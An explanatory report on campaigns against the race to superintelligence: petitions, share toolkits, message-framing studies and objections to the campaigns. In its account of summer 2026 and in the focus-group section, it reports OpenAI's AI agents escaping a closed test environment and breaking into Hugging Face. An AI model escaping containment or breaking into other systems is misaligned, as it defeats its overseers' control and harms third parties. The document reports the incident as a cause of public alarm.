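# Campaigns against the race to superintelligence: how petitions and hashtags build support, and what they change

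## The race to superintelligence and the groups that campaign against it

Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the world's largest technology companies are competing to do so. Since 2023, a growing number of advocacy groups have campaigned to slow this race, put conditions on it or end it. They collect petition signatures, write social media posts for supporters to share, buy advertising, march and organise boycotts.

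The definition of superintelligence used here comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition. Researchers have not agreed on one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, which leaves out abilities nobody pays for. Under either definition, superintelligence is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were already invoking the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), so a ban on superintelligence alone might not cover the systems they had in mind.

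### Who is racing

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have each named superintelligence as a goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim to superintelligence. Meta has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap with more than $53 billion of investment. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind tend to use other words for what they are building, but campaigners place them in the same race.

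By late 2026 these companies were using AI to build AI. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 6 September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and on 8 September it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic's stock market launch on 19 November then raised more than $81 billion, the most of any company in history, according to the AI Safety Newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

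### Why no company slows down alone

Many people inside the companies say they would like the option of going slower. A collective action problem holds them back, because all the companies might be better off if they all slowed down, but each one gains by carrying on while the others slow down. The table shows this for two companies, using invented numbers. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is company A's.

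| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down, and score the outcomes so that higher numbers are better. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the laboratories' position.

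Employees of the laboratories describe the race in similar terms. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the same logic to countries in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

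This account warrants caution because it suits the companies. A firm that truly felt trapped should welcome rules that also bind its rivals, but Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Voluntary promises have not held up well either. Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it cannot control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

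The dilemma also depends on the payoffs. Suppose racing endangers both companies, lowering each one's payoff by 2 whenever at least one of them races. If B slows down, A now gets 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down, so A prefers to slow down. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by slowing down, so A still races. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both companies slow down and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to slow down.

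Roussel and colleagues develop a fuller version of this for two states, using a model with four variables. These are how far one state leads, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how much harm a loss of control would do. In the model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other variables, each state does best to pause for its own sake. If the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, the race is the only stable result. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited, and two of the paper's seven authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, so their assessment of feasibility is hardly neutral. The model still suggests two aims for a campaign. It can try to make states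 perceive more danger, since they act on the danger they perceive, or it can press for a rule that binds every competitor at once.

### From the pause letter to the September warnings

The first large campaign text was an open letter, a public text whose force comes mainly from who signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. A year later, the institute's Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had sped up if anything, and concluded that restraint would have to come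 from lawmakers.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the signatories, along with the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Signatories did not have to endorse a particular remedy, which may be why the company heads could sign it. Campaigners have cited the executives' signatures against their companies ever since.

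The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025 and went much further. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public firmly supports it. Early signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted. Anyone can sign, and the institute has since counted more than 130,000 signatures.

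In March 2026 a coalition of unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations included the same prohibition in a longer list of principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) puts it under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", next to demands about children's chatbots, monopolies and executives' criminal liability. The declaration has 33 principles, according to the institute's own press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Including the other demands widened the coalition but made it harder to tell which demand had attracted a given supporter.

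Events that summer did more to spread the alarm. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the alignment and monitoring of AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

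Coxon's complaint was an insider's account of the collective action problem. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the argument that researchers at these companies recognise the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

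The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that within days Amodei and Altman had both publicly called for a slower pace, and attention rose again.

The surge began with an employee's resignation, not with a campaign group. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) recalls that Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years and that another Anthropic researcher's departure in February had caused only a minor stir. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in and AI's mathematical results had since made people more receptive to such warnings. Both articles were written within days of the surge's start, so their explanations are educated guesses.

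### The groups

People worried about AI safety used to work mostly out of public view, in laboratories, think tanks and government offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some of them turned to protest and public campaigning, over the objections of colleagues who feared that a broad movement would muddle the policy debate. The resulting groups differ considerably in size, method and aim.

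The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, is the most established of these groups, with more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It wrote and circulated the pause letter and the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Besides a prohibition on developing superintelligence, it asks for ordinary regulation, such as independent audits and legal liability for harm.

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants a global pause on the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers can control them. Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began gathering people online in 2023, and the movement now has chapters in 15 countries, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders, though many people confuse the two because they share a name.

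ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, focuses on superintelligence and the risk of extinction. It wants governments to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, and it uses its campaign page to encourage visitors to take action.

Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, whereas PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Stop the AI Race is a protest campaign by Michaël Trazzi, who in 2025 spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The campaign asks the head of each laboratory to promise to pause if the other laboratories do too. The request is shrewd because a company that makes the promise gives up nothing unless its rivals do the same.

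Other groups campaign on superintelligence or AI as part of a wider set of concerns. Ekō, which began in 2011 as SumOfUs, campaigns against many kinds of corporate abuse. It ran the *Statement on Superintelligence* as a parallel petition and brought in 5,000 of the signatures. Pull the Plug, a British protest group, wants the public rather than technology companies to decide how AI develops. It marched through London with PauseAI in February 2026. QuitGPT, a boycott that started in early 2026, urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It grew initially out of anger at a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so people who join it do not necessarily have a view on superintelligence.

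Irreplaceable, an American group, called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its partners include National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* presents the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger alongside complaints about lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage, and cites the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York as its model.

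### Five different demands

News reports often lump these groups together as opponents of AI. Their demands differ in what would stop and for how long.

| Demand | What would stop | When it would end | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Nothing in general; companies build under audits, liability and oversight | No end date | Future of Life Institute, Pro-Human coalition |
| Pause | Training of the most powerful systems | After a set time, or once developers can show control | 2023 letter, PauseAI |
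| Conditional prohibition | Development of superintelligence | On scientific consensus and public buy-in | *Statement on Superintelligence* |
| Treaty | Whatever the member states agree to forbid | On terms in the treaty | PauseAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Permanent stop | Development of superintelligence | Never | Stop AI |

A pause can restrict more AI development than a prohibition on superintelligence. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a limit on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The leading companies passed that level long ago, so the proposal would halt their main work today. A prohibition on superintelligence would let them continue up to a threshold that nobody has yet defined precisely.

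A treaty is a way to enforce one of the other demands, and it is the one demand that deals directly with the collective action problem. PauseAI thinks individual countries should act at once but does not expect any of them to hold back for long while others carry on. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher draws on research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, to propose an agreement under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher acknowledges that compliance would be hard to check, partly because inspectors would have to tell dangerous work from harmless work.

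A single proposal can also combine these demands. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" ask for much less. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now.

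## How campaigns describe the race, and which messages persuade

Most people encounter these demands in a post of a few dozen words. Such a post has to describe the situation in a way that makes people want to change it. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford called this kind of description a frame, and in 1988 they set out three tasks for a movement's frame: to name the problem and who is to blame, to propose a remedy, and to give people a reason to act. The third task matters because people can agree on a problem and its remedy and still do nothing.

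### One post, line by line

The Future of Life Institute has a web page of prewritten posts that supporters of its *Statement on Superintelligence* can publish under their own names. This share toolkit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, contains eight posts, three of them almost identical. One of the eight has three sentences followed by a hashtag and a link to the petition.

It opens with the problem: "AI companies are racing to build superintelligence...without knowing how to control it." This is the race frame, which describes AI development as a contest between companies that pushes each to move faster than is safe. The institute names no company, so readers don't have to know one from another, and it leaves them to imagine what happens if control fails. The claim about control became harder to dismiss in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of alignment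 science both conceded something close to it.

The institute then says, "Let's take our future back from Big Tech." This shifts the blame from AI companies to a larger and more familiar target, and gives readers a reason to act by telling them that something of theirs has been taken. It is a little inconsistent with the collective action problem, in which a company would slow down if its rivals had to, because it treats the companies as wrongdoers who have seized the public's future. Readers don't have to choose between these accounts, since a ban would address both.

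The last sentence asks readers to "Join the call for a ban on superintelligence" that would last "until it can be done safely with public buy-in". The petition is stricter, requiring broad scientific consensus on safety. None of the eight posts includes that requirement, so they leave open who would decide what counts as safe. Only two include public buy-in. Three call for a ban on "reckless development", which a hurried reader could take to mean that careful development may continue.

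One thing is missing from all eight: any account of how a signature would lead to a ban.

The other posts describe much the same problem and solution but give different reasons to act. Some invite readers to join "top AI experts, scientists, leaders & creatives", and another invites them to join the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The three near-identical posts say that most of the public agrees. One appeals to fairness, claiming that AI companies have "0 rules to follow", fewer than a neighbourhood deli. That is an exaggeration, because the European Union's AI Act already covers the most capable models. Seven of the eight posts mention racing, and none mentions extinction, jobs, children or China.

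### Other versions of the frame

Campaigners have put the problem in at least five ways, and each leads most naturally to a different remedy.

| Version | Problem and who is to blame | Remedy that follows most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Companies build an AI that nobody can control, and it kills everyone | A ban or pause until developers can show control |
| Race to replace | Companies build machines to take over people's work and relationships | Limits on what AI may replace |
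| Lack of consent | Companies decide everybody's future without asking | A vote, or some other form of public approval |
| Billionaires' power | A few owners gain wealth and control over everyone else | Competition law, taxes, public oversight |
| Jobs and children | Employers cut jobs, and chatbots harm young users | Labour protections, age limits, safety tests, liability |

The phrase "race to replace" comes from the preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which warns that machines will replace people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. Aguirre used the phrase again in the press release, where he described the movement as "an immune response" to Silicon Valley, as Hardin reported. The toolkit post describes companies racing to build a machine that does not yet exist, whereas the declaration describes a race to put machines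 in people's places, which includes chatbots that already do a counsellor's work.

The versions also rest on different assumptions about control. The warning about extinction assumes that nobody can steer a superintelligence, while the warning about billionaires' power assumes that a few people can. A technical breakthrough in alignment would weaken the first argument and strengthen the second. It would not affect the argument from consent, because people could still object that nobody asked them. The declaration reflects this objection in a clause that requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society.

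A campaign that uses several messages at once can therefore survive a setback to any one of them, but its supporters may want different things. For example, someone who signs out of concern about how chatbots affect teenagers might be satisfied with an age limit.

Polls that combine several messages in one question also can't show which of them persuades voters. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely US voters in February to choose between two visions of AI. One combined human control, protection for children, privacy, company liability and AI that doesn't replace people. The other combined fast progress, few heavy rules and safety through engineering and testing. The first won by 80% to 10%, and the institute announced that voters reject the "race to replace". But the institute itself described the losing vision as one of speed and light regulation, and voters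 could have rejected it for any of several reasons. Results for single questions in the same poll were closer together, with 77% agreeing that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment and 69% that governments should prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Several researchers have tested which version persuades by varying the message and comparing the responses. But none of the experiments described here tests the race frame itself, because none compares a post about a race with the same post without one.

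*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of themes. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take a similar step. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (human extinction and similar catastrophes). Each person saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen.

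The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. With these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well and varied least in their scores. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. A single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. The other two messages on that theme averaged zero.

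Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about existential risk did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death, have a weak grasp of exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare the risk with. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* offers more direct evidence. It sorts the reasons why 31% of respondents said they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet.

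Many of the first group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which the statement's drafters presumably included to convey the seriousness of the danger. Some who objected might still support rules for AI. Only 3% dismissed the matter as science fiction.

In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. So a message about jobs can be rated the most compelling and still fail at the third of Snow and Benford's tasks, motivating people to act.

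The paper recommends winning people over with concerns about jobs and children, then steering them towards measures that also reduce larger dangers, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Its writers concede that lawmakers might stop at parental controls. They do not include a ban on superintelligence among their measures, so their advice suits the campaigns for regulation better than it suits the petition.

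### Fear and hope

A message's tone matters as well as its theme. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI, and the fourth read nothing. The first article dwelt on the dangers, the second emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

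The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk at 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the group that read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work.

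If people support a rule partly because they expect it to work, a post that explains how a ban could come about might persuade more people than one that only demands a ban. This is a guess based on a study of articles, and nobody seems to have tested it on posts.

Both the fear and the hope articles made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months. Roniger warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she declined to make firm recommendations. A commenter pointed out that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

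### How far a message moves people

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the harms of AI, while a control group read only a definition. The article on harms covered problems such as medical errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. On seven-point scales, it lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points and had no detectable effect on views of regulation.

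So bad news moved people further than good news. But even a full page of it shifted support for regulation by only a fifth of a point, measured minutes later, and most of a toolkit's readers will see only a few lines. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to that. They showed some people one sentence on AI's dangers, including the possible end of humanity. Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no such sentence.

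Arguments about catastrophe had a similarly modest effect in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In four polls, about 570 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then each read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%.

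One of the eleven arguments was a dummy about how AI might contribute a lot to music production, but participants still rated it the third most compelling. Such ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument has changed anyone's mind, and the test of 18 messages relied on much the same kind of judgement.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. The sample was tiny and the project informal, but the result should worry campaigners, because people on social media post counterarguments in the replies.

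A pilot by Noah Wilson seems to contradict these findings, probably because he asked a different question. After about three minutes with one of four short texts on AI risk, 79% of 100 readers said they were more concerned. AI Impacts asked for an estimate twice and compared the two, while Wilson asked readers afterwards whether the text had changed their view. He had no control group, and 20 of the readers were friends and relatives, who may well have been more inclined to report concern because they knew him.

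### Warnings from experts, and a real incident

Campaigners often cite authorities, as the institute does in several toolkit posts, but of the arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. A commenter offered a plausible explanation: the text gave 5% as an example of how likely experts consider extinction, which may have lowered the estimates of the many participants who had started with a higher figure. A list of famous signatories contains no such number, so it might work differently.

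Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to take catastrophic risk seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

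In August, the American research company Engagious presented participants with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face instead of the three executives. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable effect on people who had previously thought of catastrophic risk as speculation.

It therefore recommends that a speaker begin with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, move to the Hugging Face break-in, then raise future catastrophes, and finish with specific rules. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation". The claim that AI makes people dumber failed because users did not think it was making them dumber. "AI is dehumanizing" was better received, which offers some support for language about replacement.

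The two rounds were not a controlled comparison, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Its summary includes no scores for any message and no count of participants. The participants were enthusiastic about guardrails, and the script's six measures included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", but no ban on superintelligence.

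### Why the results conflict

Existential risk ranked last of six themes in a test of 18 messages, while in another test a frightening article about it raised support for a pause. Both results can be right. The first test had no group that saw no message, and one theme had to rank last even if all six were persuasive. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 would sign a petition without reading any message, 20 after reading about extinction and 30 after reading about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled the number of signatures.

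The researchers also measured different things, and several had an interest in the subject.

| Study | People | What it measured | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Which messages people thought would move them to act | No outside funder named; the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations |
| Roniger | 1,200 | Belief about risk, policy support, intention to read and talk about it | Lightspeed Grants |
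| Georgia State experiment | 3,165 | Belief about AI's effects, support for AI and for regulation | The university provost's office |
| AI Impacts | About 570 | Belief about the chance of catastrophe | No separate funder named |
| Engagious | Not stated | Reactions to scripts, including support for specific rules | Not stated |

Two of the four people who wrote the 18-message study work for the Seismic Foundation, which has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The study recommends campaigning around everyday harms. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suspect that such backers influence how it words questions about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That suspicion carries less weight here because the result was so unfavorable to arguments about extinction.

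None of the five studies recorded what people did, though two asked about hypothetical actions. A better test would send different posts to randomly chosen groups and count the signatures from each group. It would also need to be recent, since four of the five studies predate the Hugging Face break-in and all five predate the warnings of September 2026.

Present evidence gives campaigners who want regulation good reason to start with jobs, children and a real incident. The choice is harder for those who want a ban on superintelligence. Fear of catastrophe makes a ban seem proportionate, and Roniger's experiment suggests that it increases support for stopping, even if it's a poor way to open a conversation.

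### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

In a rival version of the race frame, the racers are countries. If the United States and China are competing for superintelligence, a ban in only one of them looks like surrender. In the dial tests, Engagious found that conservatives were more concerned than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and that some conservative men feared nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. The toolkit contains no answer to this worry for supporters to use.

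A country can have reason to race to superintelligence even if whoever builds it may well lose control of it, which weakens the common reply that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Suppose a country gains 10 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control, loses 10 if its rival does so, and loses 100 if whoever builds it loses control. If the chance of losing control is 50% and the rival will go ahead regardless, racing and winning is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45, while letting the rival win is worth −0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −55. Both prospects are dreadful, but racing is better. With these payoffs, it stays better at any level of danger short of certainty, as long as the danger is the same whoever wins.

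Two further claims can make the reply work. One is that haste makes an accident more likely. If racing raises the chance of losing control from 50% to 60%, racing is worth −56, and standing back, at −55, becomes the better choice. The other is that the rival would stop too. The petition does not single out any country, and its supporters can argue that they want both sides bound. Most of the worried men in the dial tests favoured a binding international agreement, so the objection may lead people to support a treaty rather than reject the campaign.

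A treaty might not hold, because compliance would be hard to check. People who think that America could control a superintelligence, or that China would cheat undetected, have a coherent reason to reject the petition, and a slogan about Big Tech does not address it.

### Does the alarm advertise the companies?

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligence help the companies building it. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may respond mainly to that implication. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a version of this argument about wealthy countries, claiming that talk of existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy there at the expense of poorer countries. Other critics dispute the risk itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenges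 the reasoning that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment.

Warnings about AI don't seem to work as advertising for it among the public. The single sentence that mentioned the end of humanity was associated with slightly lower support for developing AI, and the Georgia State article on more ordinary harms lowered support considerably. Such warnings clearly didn't keep investors away from Anthropic, whose record stock market launch came about two months after its head of alignment science warned of extinction. But one launch in the middle of a boom can't show whether the warnings attracted any investors.

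A warning can be true even if it profits the person who gives it, so the objection is about whom to believe. It has most force against campaigners who rely on quotations from chief executives, and much less against those who point to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had little reason to advertise. People who suspect hype can also support a ban. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, endorsed the declaration as an individual, and it includes the prohibition on superintelligence.

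### Does it draw attention from present harms?

The third objection is that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, disinformation and other damage that AI does now. In an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

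Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic AI risk makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work. They read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then reported their concerns.

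People worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Worrying more about one danger of AI apparently doesn't make people worry less about the others. There is little sign that Hoes set out to please the extinction campaigners. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes announced that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom".

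The headline experiments answer the objection about distraction for individual readers, but they cannot rule out distraction among legislators, editors and charitable funders. These groups work under tighter limits, because an hour of committee time or a grant that goes to one problem cannot go to another.

Messages about bias may also distract people from the risk of an AI takeover. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners on bias and discrimination to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it has no awareness or consciousness. In interviews, this definition seemed to reassure people who had said that AI might one day take over. The institute, an American non-profit that researches how to communicate social issues, counts that as a success because it wants people to see AI as a technology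 that humans can control, whereas the toolkit posts start from the opposite claim.

Some of the evidence behind the advice is old. FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 Americans between July 2022 and March 2023, starting before ChatGPT existed, although it held its last 50 interviews in August 2024. It did not ask about a ban on superintelligence. Still, coalitions like the one behind the declaration include both kinds of campaigner, so a member who follows this advice exactly will calm the fear that another member's posts depend on.

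## How a petition collects signatures and what the count shows

People who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still sign the same petition. A petition is a request to decision-makers that anyone may sign, and its influence depends mainly on the number of signatures, whereas an open letter's depends more on who signed. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is both a petition and an open letter. More than 800 experts and public figures had signed it when it came out on 22 October 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and members of the public then added their names.

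### A text that rivals can sign

The statement is 30 words long. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must hold, so the prohibition would stay if scientists were satisfied but the public still objected. Even meeting both would not end it automatically, because "not lifted before" sets only a minimum.

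The 30-word statement does not specify which government would impose the ban, how to recognise superintelligence before it exists, or who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. Each omission makes the statement easier to sign. A call for a United Nations agency might have put off Steve Bannon, for example, and people who worry about China might have objected to a ban in America alone.

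The Future of Life Institute gives the reasons for a ban in a separate paragraph headed "Context", which lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Signatories don't have to share any particular one. The institute says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. An opinion is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a long public list of names weakens that fear.

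The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* used the same method in 2023. The center kept the statement to one sentence because people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

The Center for AI Safety reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others criticised the brief 2025 statement for not explaining how a moratorium would work, and that the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. Senator Sanders's bill, eleven months later, was an attempt to turn a ban into law, but the statement may not have prompted it.

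Some rivals sign the same letter despite being too far apart to agree on any remedy. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter published around Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, has among its signatories Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" has urged people to build AI faster. Both have a low opinion of Anthropic but would struggle to write a joint policy on superintelligence, so the letter accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power, and proposes no law.

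A long text can also build a coalition if it gives every partner something. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists about 40 organisations as endorsers, including the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. An endorsement can bring in a large membership, though many members may never have read the declaration's 33 principles.

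### Famous names first

A petition of this kind starts well before its launch. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the 2023 pause letter. They report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in the industry weeks before publishing the letter.

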